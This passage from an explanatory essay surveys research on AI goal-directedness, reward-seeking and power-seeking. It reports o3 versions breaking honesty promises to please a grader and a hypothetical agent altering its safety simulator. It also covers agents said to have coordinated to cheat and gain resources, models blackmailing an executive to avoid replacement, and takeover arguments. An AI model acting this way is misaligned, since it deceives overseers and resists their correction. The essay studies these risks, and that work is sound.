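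It is hard to find out what a model could do if it tried. Everitt and colleagues broke each task into parts and tested them separately. For example, in a task with blocks between 5 and 10 cm high, each measurement had a typical error of 10%. One measurement of an 8 cm block would typically be off by 0.8 cm, but the average of 16 would be off by only 0.2 cm. The researchers first asked each model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the full task with errors of that size.

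One study tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on four tasks, with three to five blocks and 30 runs for each setting. Most models were not fully goal-directed, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full capabilities.

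These results support the view that capability and motivation are separable. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built a specified tower almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models when building was part of a larger task, so their goal-directedness was lower. The models' ranking on goal-directedness stayed roughly the same across tasks and was only weakly related to their performance. Instructions had a modest effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement did not bring it close to its full capability.

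Part of the shortfall could still come from a lack of skill at combining the steps. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, though they needed a nudge on three of the four tasks. A model may also have a competing goal. If its developers trained it to keep answers short, it might stop measuring early to keep its answer short. The study measures commitment to the goal in the prompt, so a low score could come from weak motivation or from a stronger motivation to do something else. The researchers ran the tests in March and April 2025, mostly on models without built-in reasoning, because reasoning models often made up the environment's replies.

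Behaviour alone may not reveal which goal a system is pursuing. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore proposes both testing the system in altered environments and examining the information inside the model.

### Are failures on hard tasks coherent?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) found in *The Hot Mess of AI* that failures on long tasks mostly do not look like steady pursuit of the wrong target. We might expect that pattern if success at long tasks depends on steady pursuit of a target.

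Their method starts from a standard result in statistics:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far a system's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around their own average. For example, two thermostats are set to 20 degrees. One always heats the room to 23, and the other heats it to 17 on half of all days and 23 on the rest. Both have an average squared error of 9, which is all bias for the first and all variance for the second. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first thermostat and 1 for the second.

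The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models on science and general knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about safety. They generally gave each model every question at least 30 times. Failures became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The pattern also held between long and short attempts at the same question, even though these were about equally accurate, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because harder questions take longer.

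The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were equally or more incoherent, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained models of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models got closer to the right point, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance. They apparently learned the objective before they learned to pursue it consistently.

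Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a bad goal. Their results count against any simple rule that smarter systems have more coherent goals. But error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while behaviour becomes steadier. If bias² falls from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 3, error-incoherence rises from 40% to 75%, although the system is more accurate and less erratic.

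Scattered failures also do not mean a system has no goal. An archer whose misses land all around the bullseye is still aiming at it. The tasks in this study had clear right answers and, in the researchers' judgement, rewarded more or less what their designers intended. Hägele and colleagues warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could become the main source of error as models improve. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance, but an agent in the real world often cannot undo a step and try again.

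### Agents with nothing to do

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told six leading models of 2025 that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and the agent's notes at the end of one cycle became its starting point for the next. The agents could store and look up memories and message a human operator, who usually only replied.

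In seven of the 18 runs, the agent invented a project. One agent running o3 wrote an outline on the behaviour of ant colonies, then devised an algorithm in which some of the ants' chemical trails repel instead of attract. It wrote a program to test the algorithm and found four bugs by working through the code step by step, because it couldn't run it. In four runs, the agents experimented on themselves. An agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro incorrectly predicted its own first action in the next cycle. In the remaining seven runs, the agents wrote philosophy about their own nature.

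The choice depended heavily on the model. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy, while Grok 4 did something different each time. All of these systems were highly capable, so their capability did not determine what they did. This result fits the orthogonality thesis, but it fits less well with the idea that a capable model does nothing until somebody gives it a goal.

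However, the agents did have an instruction of a sort, since they were told in their prompt that they were designed for "continuous exploration" and had to choose what to explore. A different prompt might have produced idle agents. Szeider suspects that the patterns come from the models' training data and design, and does not take them as evidence of self-awareness.

No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. This is mildly reassuring, but the agents had only a notebook and a message box, which gave them few ways to seek power. Eighteen runs are also too few to rule out uncommon behaviour. Something that happens in 15% of runs would be absent from all 18 about one time in 20.

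### What training for competence added to o3

The studies above used finished models. To see whether training for competence changes what a model pursues, researchers need to compare versions of the same model from different points in its training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from a run of reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts. The run aimed at capability and included no safety training.

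The researchers wanted to know whether the model had started to pursue the grader's approval instead of what its developers or users intended. They call this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what the developers want, so a reward-seeking model behaves like one that does what they intended. Asking the model directly doesn't help much, since it may recognise the question as a test and give the answer it expects the tester to like.

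The team therefore changed what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which stated that the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents stating the reverse. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models respond, so the copies had no example to imitate. If each copy then does more of what its own documents said the grader rewards than the other copy does, the model is sensitive to what it thinks the grader rewards. Using this method, the team correctly identified whom three specially trained test models were trying to please.

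One test forced the model to choose between keeping a promise of honesty and breaking it to complete a programming task. These were the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewarded task completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 for the late version. The model's written reasoning sometimes acknowledged that this conflicted with what its developers wanted, then favored what the grader was believed to reward. The model could therefore understand its developers' wishes and still do something else, which is hard to reconcile with the hope that a system able to clarify its instructions would act on what people meant.

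Choices with no moral content followed a similar trend. The team tested choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, and averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks. The model increasingly followed the grader over users or leadership during the run, although the strength of this tendency varied between tasks. When the documents set users against leadership and left the grader out, the pattern changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, training the model to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

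Højmark and colleagues provide the best evidence here against the idea that developers can add capability without changing motivation. Their evidence comes largely from coding tasks, however, and the versions of o3 had not received the safety training that a released model would. The study also does not show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. It does not refute the orthogonality thesis, which allows any pairing of intelligence and goals but does not predict which pairings a particular kind of training will produce.

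### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Training can strengthen a trait that nobody set out to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks such traits with an equation that George Price introduced in 1970 to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, it is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

where $\bar{z}$ is how common a trait is, $w$ is how strongly training reinforces each attempt, and $\bar{w}$ is the average of $w$. The covariance is positive whenever attempts with the trait tend to earn more reward. Suppose a model thinks about the grader in 10% of its attempts, and that these succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40% of the time. If training reinforces each attempt in proportion to its success, the share rises to about 14% after one round and to more than 85% after ten, even though the reward depends only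 on success.

More varied training tasks could strengthen this effect. *Physics of RL* describes a simple mathematical model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if training is diverse enough. For a fixed amount of training, more variety should favour strategies that work on every task.

Training on more kinds of task can favor a general strategy over tricks that each work in only one kind. Suppose training has 1,000 rounds, split evenly among the kinds of task, and each round makes whatever strategy succeeded 1% more likely relative to its rivals. A trick gains only when its kind of task comes up, while the strategy "work out what the grader checks and provide it" can gain in every round. If that strategy starts out 10,000 times less likely than each trick, it will still be slightly behind after training on 10 kinds of task, but almost twice as likely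 as each trick after training on 100. With only one kind of task it would never catch up, because the trick would gain just as often.

A model that sincerely tries to do what its developers intend will do well on every task, just as a reward-seeking model will, as long as the grader rewards what they intend. Training then favors neither model. When the grader makes a mistake, such as accepting a program that passes the tests without solving the problem, the reward-seeking model scores higher and training favors it. Better grading removes that advantage, but it also removes the cases in which the two models would behave differently, so developers cannot tell from the scores which one they have trained.

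## The argument from capability to catastrophe, premise by premise

A capable system could have a lasting goal that nobody intended and still do no great harm. It might have no use for power, no realistic chance of getting it, or a strong aversion to what it would have to do to get it. The best-known arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe of its own accord therefore have several premises, and only some of them are about capability. The argument in *The Problem*, for example, depends on AI progress continuing past the human level, but also on the resulting systems pursuing goals, and the wrong ones. Without the premise about wrong goals, the argument gives no reason to expect a catastrophe.

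The philosopher Joe Carlsmith laid out the premises in more detail in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which is about systems with three properties. *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power when done very well, such as hacking, scientific research or political strategy. *Agentic planning* means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. *Strategic awareness* means that the model is reasonably accurate about what would follow from gaining and keeping power. A program that designs proteins better than any biochemist could have advanced capability without the other two properties.

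Strategic awareness is a kind of situational knowledge, so Carlsmith's conditions included part of the agent's context from the start. None of the three properties determines the system's objectives. An excellent and entirely loyal assistant would have all three, so the 2022 report needed further premises about misaligned goals.

### What an AI needs before it would go rogue

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith asks what would have to be true of an AI for it to go *rogue*, or seek power in problematic ways that nobody intended. Power here includes money, freedom and protection from modification. He divides these prerequisites into agency, motivation and incentive.

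There are four agency prerequisites. The AI has to be capable of agentic planning, and its behaviour in the case at hand has to come from such planning. A language model that writes a decent business plan on request has not necessarily chosen its words by predicting their effects. The AI also has to stick to a plan long enough to finish it, unlike a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and soon gives up. Finally, it has to consider a rogue option.

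An AI might fail to consider such an option for different reasons. An honest accountant may never have thought of embezzling and would reject the idea at once if she did, while a ruthless accountant may have overlooked an easy theft. Carlsmith argues that it is riskier to rely on the ruthless accountant's kind of failure, because safety then depends on a very intelligent system continuing to make mistakes by its own standards.

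The motivation prerequisites are *consequentialism* and an *adequate time horizon*. The AI has to care at least partly about outcomes in the world, since otherwise power would not help it get anything. It also has to care about those outcomes for long enough to acquire power and use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit in principle from hacking into more computers, but it wouldn't have time.

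Carlsmith thinks current agents already meet several of these conditions, at least weakly. He expects more capable agents to meet them too, because companies want assistants that can run an experiment or a business. He is less sure about the time horizon. A customer may want help growing a company over five years, but hardly anyone is trying to build an AI that maximises their wealth for all time. A long horizon could still arise by accident, for instance if an AI learned a version of harmlessness that covered harm in the distant future.

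The incentive prerequisite is that going rogue has to make sense overall, given everything the AI wants and all its options. Carlsmith says discussions of AI risk often pass over this too quickly, and that his own earlier report did so to some extent.

### The employee and the $10 million

His example is an employee wondering whether to hack into her company's payment system. If she succeeds, she will have about $10 million, but she will have to abandon her normal life, move to another country and live under a false identity. She puts her chance of success at 50%.

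Carlsmith compares the attempt with the employee's best honest option, which is to keep doing her job, and identifies four attitudes that affect her decision. *Satisfaction* is how good the honest option seems to her, including her salary and how much she likes the work. *Ambition* is how much she wants the pay-out, here $10 million to spend in hiding. *Inhibition* is how much she dislikes what she would have to do to get it, such as lying and stealing. *Failure aversion* is how much she wants to avoid a failed attempt, which might lead only to an error message or might lead to prison.

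He does not turn this into an equation or assume that agents calculate expected values exactly. As a simplification, however, we can put all four attitudes on one scale and let $p$ be her estimate of the chance of success. She attempts the theft if

$$p(A - I) - (1 - p)F > S$$

where $A$ is ambition, $I$ inhibition, $F$ failure aversion and $S$ satisfaction. The left side is the average value to her of making the attempt. Suppose that $A$ is 100, $I$ is 30, $F$ is 40 and $S$ is 20. At even odds the attempt is worth $0.5 \times 70 - 0.5 \times 40 = 15$, which is less than 20, so she stays at her desk. Changing any one of the numbers can reverse the decision:

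| What changes | Value of attempting | Value of staying | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 20 | Stays |
| Satisfaction falls from 20 to 10 | 15 | 10 | Steals |
| Ambition rises from 100 to 120 | 25 | 20 | Steals |
| Inhibition falls from 30 to 10 | 25 | 20 | Steals |
| Failure aversion falls from 40 to 20 | 25 | 20 | Steals |
| Chance of success rises from 50% to 60% | 26 | 20 | Steals |

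In the last row her motives are exactly what they were. She wants the money no more than before, has the same scruples and fears prison just as much. She has only become a better hacker. Rearranging the inequality gives the chance of success at which she changes her mind:

$$p > \frac{S + F}{A - I + F} = \frac{60}{110} \approx 0.55$$

Someone who watched her for years while her chances were below 55% would see an honest employee and might conclude that she had no interest in theft.

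Greater skill can also keep her honest. If it earns her a promotion that raises her satisfaction to 30, she stays even when the attempt has a 60% chance of success, because the attempt is worth only 26. An AI's best legitimate option might likewise improve as the AI becomes more useful, but only if people give it something it values.

Carlsmith distinguishes *motivation control*, which shapes what an AI wants, from *option control*, which shapes what it can do and what happens if it does it. Societies use both against crime, by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by making theft difficult. He thinks AI safety work has focused too much on two extremes: an AI that people could trust with unlimited power, and safeguards that would hold against an AI with the worst possible motives. The employee's company could keep her honest without either, by giving her a modest pay rise and slightly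 improving its firewall.

### When success is almost certain

As $p$ approaches 1, the term $(1 - p)F$ disappears and the inequality becomes

$$A - I > S$$

Failure aversion no longer deters the employee when success is likely enough. Even if her dread of failure rose from 40 to 1,000, she would still attempt the theft once her chance of success passed about 95%. A harsher punishment raises this threshold but never to 100%, provided that she would prefer the money to her job after allowing for her scruples.

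Inhibition is more durable. If it rose to 90, the money would be worth only 10 to her after subtracting it. Her job would be worth 20, so she would never steal however good a hacker she became. But that assumes every route to the money involves the same acts. She might be unwilling to lie to a colleague but see nothing wrong with collecting fractions of a cent that the payment software rounds away. Her choice therefore depends on the smallest $I$ among the routes open to her, and a more capable agent generally has more routes. AI researchers call this the problem of the *nearest unblocked strategy*. If one route involves nothing she minds, the only remaining condition is $A > S$.

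Bostrom calls an extreme case of this a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources big enough for complete domination of the world. Carlsmith reads much of the classic literature as assuming something slightly stronger, a superintelligent AI that can take over very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI has little reason to fear failure and can probably find a route that its inhibitions allow. It only has to prefer having taken over to its best alternative.

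Even a modest goal could then be enough. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI told to make one paperclip takes over the world to be more certain that it has succeeded. Suppose the AI is already 99.9% sure that the paperclip exists, that controlling the world would raise this to 99.99%, and that a failed takeover would leave it with no paperclip. It will prefer a takeover only if its chance of success is above about 99.91%. So a weak motive can lead to an extreme act, but only if the AI is almost certain to succeed.

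Developers might be able to block more routes than the classic argument allows. Carlsmith points out that if they had good control over an AI's inhibitions, they could make it averse to lying, manipulation, hacking and taking over the world itself. In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that safety can rest mainly on an AI's motives to reject rogue actions, so the AI does not need to share people's long-term aims. This leaves more room for error, just as many image classifiers are reliable enough to use even though they do not see as people do and odd images can fool them. He accepts that an AI which also had long-term aims of its own might find an unblocked route, and that strange motives are hard to predict in new situations.

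Whether any AI will have a decisive strategic advantage is a separate question. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible if capabilities rise very fast, but far from obvious. When the first superintelligent AI arrived, slightly weaker AI systems would already have strengthened computer security and might be monitoring the new system, and rival developers would also have powerful systems.

But people would then depend on those other systems. An AI meant to monitor another might approve actions it recognises as dangerous, or several AIs might independently stop following instructions. Carlsmith calls it *global vulnerability* when humanity keeps control only through some combination of AIs not choosing to seek power and people actively restricting what AIs can do. He expects the current path to lead there by default, even if no single AI ever has a decisive advantage.

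Cooperation between AIs also has drawbacks. Suppose an accomplice would raise the employee's chance of success to 80% but would take half the money, which reduces her ambition from 100 to 60. The attempt is then worth $0.8 \times 30 - 0.2 \times 40 = 16$, and she stays. AIs with different goals would similarly have to share power, which makes a joint takeover less attractive to each of them. Copies of one model might share a goal and so avoid this drawback, unless each copy wanted power for itself.

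All of these calculations use the agent's own estimate of its chances, which could be badly wrong. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that an AI could take dangerous actions as part of a plan with no plausible chance of success. Current models are very good at tasks with checkable results, such as hacking, but much worse at judging whether a step would serve a larger plan. Training might also leave them inclined to seek power whether or not it is useful. Taylor therefore expects this danger to arrive earlier than rational power-seeking. If so, an AI could make a harmful bid for power without meeting the incentive prerequisite, which is necessary only for a sensible bid, and strong technical skills combined with poor judgement could be worse than either alone. An attempt bound to fail would be less likely to deprive humanity of its future, but it could still do a lot of damage.

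### Instrumental convergence and its critics

Instrumental convergence is the usual explanation for why an AI might seek power even if it only wants to prove theorems. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources, unless something counteracted these tendencies. Bostrom generalised the idea in 2012, arguing that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain means because those means help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. For example, someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to build the world's longest model railway can both use money, and both need to stay alive.

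The explainer *instrumental convergence* applies the same reasoning in reverse. If we found a huge machine strung with superconducting cables, we could infer, even without knowing what it was for, that technologically advanced aliens had built it, because such cables would suit so many purposes.

In terms of the employee's decision, instrumental convergence is a reason to expect $A$ to be above zero. That is enough if success is certain, there is no inhibition and the honest option is worth nothing. Otherwise, the size of $A$ and the other three attitudes also matter.

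In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the thesis formally, using decision theory to work out what an agent would tend to choose if its basic desires were random. He finds that such an agent leans towards options that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later. He does not find similar tendencies towards the other means on Bostrom's list, which include self-improvement and acquiring resources, and he concludes that his results support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

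A simple case shows why an agent tends to keep its choices open. Suppose a red door leads to one outcome, and a blue door leads to a room from which the agent can reach any of nine others. If the agent ranks all ten outcomes at random, its favourite is behind the blue door nine times out of ten. If the blue door also led to only one outcome, the agent would be equally likely to prefer either door, even if that outcome were immense wealth, because an agent with random desires is as likely to hate being rich as to love it.

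The best reply to Gallow is that nobody will build an AI with random desires. His model assumes that how much an agent values one possible world is independent of how much it values another, but an AI that wants to design good proteins will value most worlds in which it has more computing power. Developers train AI for tasks that resources help with, so the goals it acquires may converge more than random ones do. They could also converge less, if training produces agents that want to answer a question honestly and then stop. The tendencies that Gallow does find also pose a risk, because an AI that preserves its desires is difficult to correct.

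Several mathematicians and computer scientists have proved *power-seeking theorems*, which extend the reasoning about the doors to much larger sets of choices. The best known, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), shows that in certain environments most possible reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how far such theorems support claims about existential risk. He describes instrumental convergence as the idea that many agents will find power useful for their goals and will therefore pursue it. That inference is a large step, because the drawbacks of getting something useful may outweigh the benefits. Getting from pursuing power to disempowering humanity takes a further step, since the agent that chooses the blue door keeps nine options open without taking anything from anyone.

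A defender can answer that the theorems only have to support one premise. Other premises cover the rest, such as that AIs and people will want the same limited resources and that a very capable AI could take them with little effort or risk. This is a reasonable reply, but a defender who gives it concedes that instrumental convergence alone does not lead to catastrophe.

Another objection is to the claim that agents will protect their goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If rationality demands only that an agent choose good means to its goals, an agent that drops a goal no longer has to choose means to it. A LessWrong comment on the paper replies that this is a dispute about the word "goal". The commenter is worried about agents that want things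 the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder. Gandhi would surely have refused a pill that made him a murderer, because he cared about the victims, not about being consistent. The reply works for agents that care about outcomes in this way, but it gives no reason to think that every intelligent system does.

The pseudonymous writer Arepo (2026) attacks the concept more broadly in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, arguing that it is perhaps too murky to have made any meaningful predictions. Arepo suspects that nobody can repair its definition, and argues that even the most favourable interpretation Arepo could find predicts AI behaviour much less well than a good model should. Arepo also compares it with other sweeping predictions made before there was evidence, which have a poor record, and thinks that forecasts of an AI takeover depend heavily on it as an unstated assumption.

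Critics are right that much of the literature is vague, and Carlsmith makes a milder version of the same criticism. But we can remove much of the vagueness by describing a particular agent's options and attitudes. If an agent needs more computing power to finish its task, knows how to get it and has no inhibition against doing so, the thesis predicts that the agent will tend to take it. The prediction is weaker if the agent could finish without it. Researchers can test both predictions.

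Some recent behaviour looks like what Omohundro described. In an anniversary post about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount that groups of AI agents coordinated in the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. The agents may have worked out that resources would help them, or they may have repeated habits that training had rewarded. Instrumental convergence predicts only the first, so incidents like these cannot settle the argument until somebody establishes which explanation is correct.

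### A slightly wrong objective and a perfect optimiser

The paperclip and $10 million examples don't cover the most ordinary way an AI's goal can be wrong, which is that somebody specified it imperfectly. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a result about what happens when a very capable agent pursues such a goal.

In the model, a designer has preferences about outcomes that are too complicated to write down, so the agent gets a proxy, such as a score from a neural network trained on people's choices. The proxy depends only on the outcome and not on how the agent produced it, so an objective that rewarded an agent for imitating human actions would not qualify. The designer fixes the proxy in advance. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the behaviour with the highest expected score.

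One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on how few outages there are and whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective systems shut off power when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. To keep passing the tests, it also alters the simulator. Its score is excellent, but the grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could forbid these two tricks, but there are too many others to list in advance.

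Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing the outcomes of two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen score for what its camera sees would rearrange the world into whatever scored best, and people would almost certainly hate the result. The researchers set a threshold between the values of these two outcomes and count any performance below it as catastrophic.

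The model assumes that simple or random behaviour is safe because it takes skill to do serious damage to a complicated world. A coding agent that typed at random, for example, would struggle to get a single change accepted. The theorem does not establish this assumption, since the threshold can be no higher than what the best uninformed behaviour achieves. The assumption suits an agent that has to submit its code for approval, but it would suit an agent with direct control of a chemical plant much less well, because random commands there could kill people.

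The main theorem gives the least information that the proxy must contain about the designer's real preferences if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

$$\mathbb{I}(r^*; \hat{r}) \geq \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; d_{\text{KL}}\!\left(V^\dagger \,\|\, \bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2\right)$$

Here $r^*$ is the designer's true reward, $\hat{r}$ is the proxy, and $\mathbb{I}$ measures in bits how much one reveals about the other. $V^\dagger$ is the threshold. $\bar{V}$ and $\bar{\sigma}$ are the average and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises an objective that has nothing to do with the designer's. $p_{\text{att}}$ is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, taking the outcome for which that chance is highest. The remaining function is a standard measure of how different two probabilities are:

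$$d_{\text{KL}}(x \,\|\, y) = x\log_2\frac{x}{y} + (1-x)\log_2\frac{1-x}{1-y}$$

In a simple case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. The agent goes down the proxy's ranking until it reaches an outcome it can bring about. The designer does not know in advance which outcome that will be, so safe outcomes have to fill the top of the ranking, a very long list of roughly $1/p_{\text{att}}$ outcomes.

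Suppose that one outcome in 1,000 is safe, one in a million is attainable, and the designer wants at least an even chance of safety. The formula then requires about 2 bits for each of a million outcomes, or about 250 kilobytes in total, which any developer could supply. The theorem is alarming only if the true numbers are vastly larger, as Marklund and colleagues argue they are. For their coding agent, an outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrative, not measured.

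The researchers also study a restrained agent, which is penalised for moving away from the best uninformed behaviour. They prove that, under mild conditions, there is always some proxy with which a sufficiently restrained agent does better than that behaviour, however few bits the proxy contains. A proxy that leads to catastrophe when an unrestrained agent pursues it can therefore be useful when the agent is restrained. The proofs do not show how much capability it takes to get from the useful outcome to the catastrophic one.

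This contradicts the safety inference for any agent that fits the model. The agent's objective never changes, but the outcome goes from good to catastrophic because the agent gets better at pursuing that objective. However, the fixed objective is an assumption of the model, so we can't use the model to determine whether a capable system would have one.

Some of the other assumptions are also unrealistic. In the main theorem, an agent that learns one outcome is good learns nothing about any other. In reality, somebody who dislikes a blackout on Monday will dislike one on Tuesday. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes and none between groups, and it gives a bound of the same form. Real learning falls somewhere between these extremes, and Marklund and colleagues leave the general case to future work. They also assume that there is no relation between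 which outcomes are attainable and which ones the designer values. This is probably too pessimistic, because people have spent centuries making good outcomes easier to reach and disasters harder.

Developers can also correct a proxy while the agent is working, but the theorem's model assumes they cannot. Marklund and colleagues suggest such continual feedback as one way to reduce the risk. They state that their results apply to any objective that current industrial methods produce, but this claim covers only the objective, not the agent. Deployed language models have frozen parameters and do not explicitly maximise anything. Whether they behave as if they did is disputed. Hägele and colleagues found scattered failures, unlike those of the theorem's steady optimiser, but the late versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied behave more like it. The theorem is best read as a warning about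 what could happen if agents optimised more consistently.

### What capability contributes to each premise

Capability bears on almost every premise of the argument, but it does not establish them all:

| Premise | What greater capability does | What else the premise needs |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can plan and understands how to gain power | Largely supplies it | Access to facts about its situation |
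| It follows its plans through | Makes it likelier, because long tasks require it | People who run it as an agent |
| It cares about outcomes over a long period | Makes it likelier, if training on long tasks produces such goals | Evidence about what training produces |
| Its goals conflict with people's | Does not supply it, but makes an existing error more dangerous | Evidence that developers specified or trained the goals wrongly |
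| Going rogue is its best option | Raises the chance of success and opens more routes | Enough ambition to outweigh satisfaction and inhibition |
| People fail to stop it | Makes it harder to restrain | Evidence about safeguards and rival systems |

The kind of capability matters as well as the amount. The pseudonymous writer williawa (2026) argues in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* that current AIs are already somewhat misaligned, and that weakness at conceptual reasoning is a large part of why they don't scheme. Scheming means deceiving people to gain power later. Conceptual reasoning is the kind that philosophy requires, where no experiment or proof can settle a question. If williawa is right, a model could become far better at programming without becoming much more dangerous, and then become dangerous through an improvement that hardly affected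 its programming scores. The claim is speculative, but it fits the employee's case, in which a small rise in one number reversed the decision.

Carlsmith's 2022 report gives a rough idea of how much the premises that are not about capability matter. He estimated the probability of each premise by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true. He put 65% on it becoming feasible to build systems with his three properties, 80% on strong incentives to build them, and 40% on aligned systems being much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use. He then put 65% on some of these misaligned systems seeking power in highly damaging ways, 40% on this permanently disempowering humanity, and 95% on that being an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5%, but he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10% by the 2022 version.

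If we treat the first premise as certain and leave the rest unchanged, the product rises only from 5% to 8%. That understates the effect of capability, because a more capable system would also be more likely to succeed at disempowering humanity. Raising that probability from 40% to 80% brings the product to about 16%. But halving the 40% for misalignment would bring the product back to 8% without making the systems any less capable.

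## Experiments that change an AI's goals and situation but not its ability

Carlsmith's percentages are judgements, but researchers can measure some of the factors behind them. They take one model, leave its parameters unchanged, vary its instructions or surroundings, and count how often it does something harmful. This is the most direct test of the claim about motivation and context, because the model's capability is the same in every condition.

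Experiments that vary an AI's goals and situation but not its ability can't show that motivation and context matter more than ability. A prompt can also change what a model is able to do, for instance by revealing a method it wouldn't have found otherwise, so a good experiment has to separate this effect from changes in what the model is inclined to do.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere tested 16 models from several developers. In one scenario, the model handles email for a fictional company, Summit Bridge, and has the harmless goal of making American industry more competitive. It reads that an executive plans to shut it down at five o'clock and replace it with a model that has a different goal. Other emails show that the executive is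 having an affair. Nobody suggests using that information, but the model can send emails.

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The scenario combines a goal conflict with a threat of replacement, so Lynch and colleagues also tested each pressure separately. When the replacement shared the model's goal, most models used blackmail much less often, though Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate hardly changed. Models from several developers leaked confidential documents in another scenario, where the company's new direction conflicted with the model's goal but nobody threatened to replace the model. With neither pressure, every model cooperated completely or almost completely.

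These differences are very large for systems whose capability stayed the same. A model that writes a competent blackmail letter under pressure could presumably have written one without that pressure.

Lynch and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was real or a test. It chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the scenario was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test. This is weaker evidence than the other comparisons because the researchers did not assign the belief, and whatever led the model to call a scenario real might also have made blackmail more likely. Still, the result counts against the view that the models were just playing along with an obvious fiction, since that would predict more blackmail in the runs that the model took for a test.

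*Agentic Misalignment* attracted a lot of attention, partly because of how Anthropic described it. Anthropic's announcement, quoted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), said the behaviour came from "deliberate strategic reasoning" and not from confusion or error. Anthropic added that it knew of no such case in real deployments.

### Lessons from a chimpanzee

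Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Those attempts produced memorable anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee called Washoe signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

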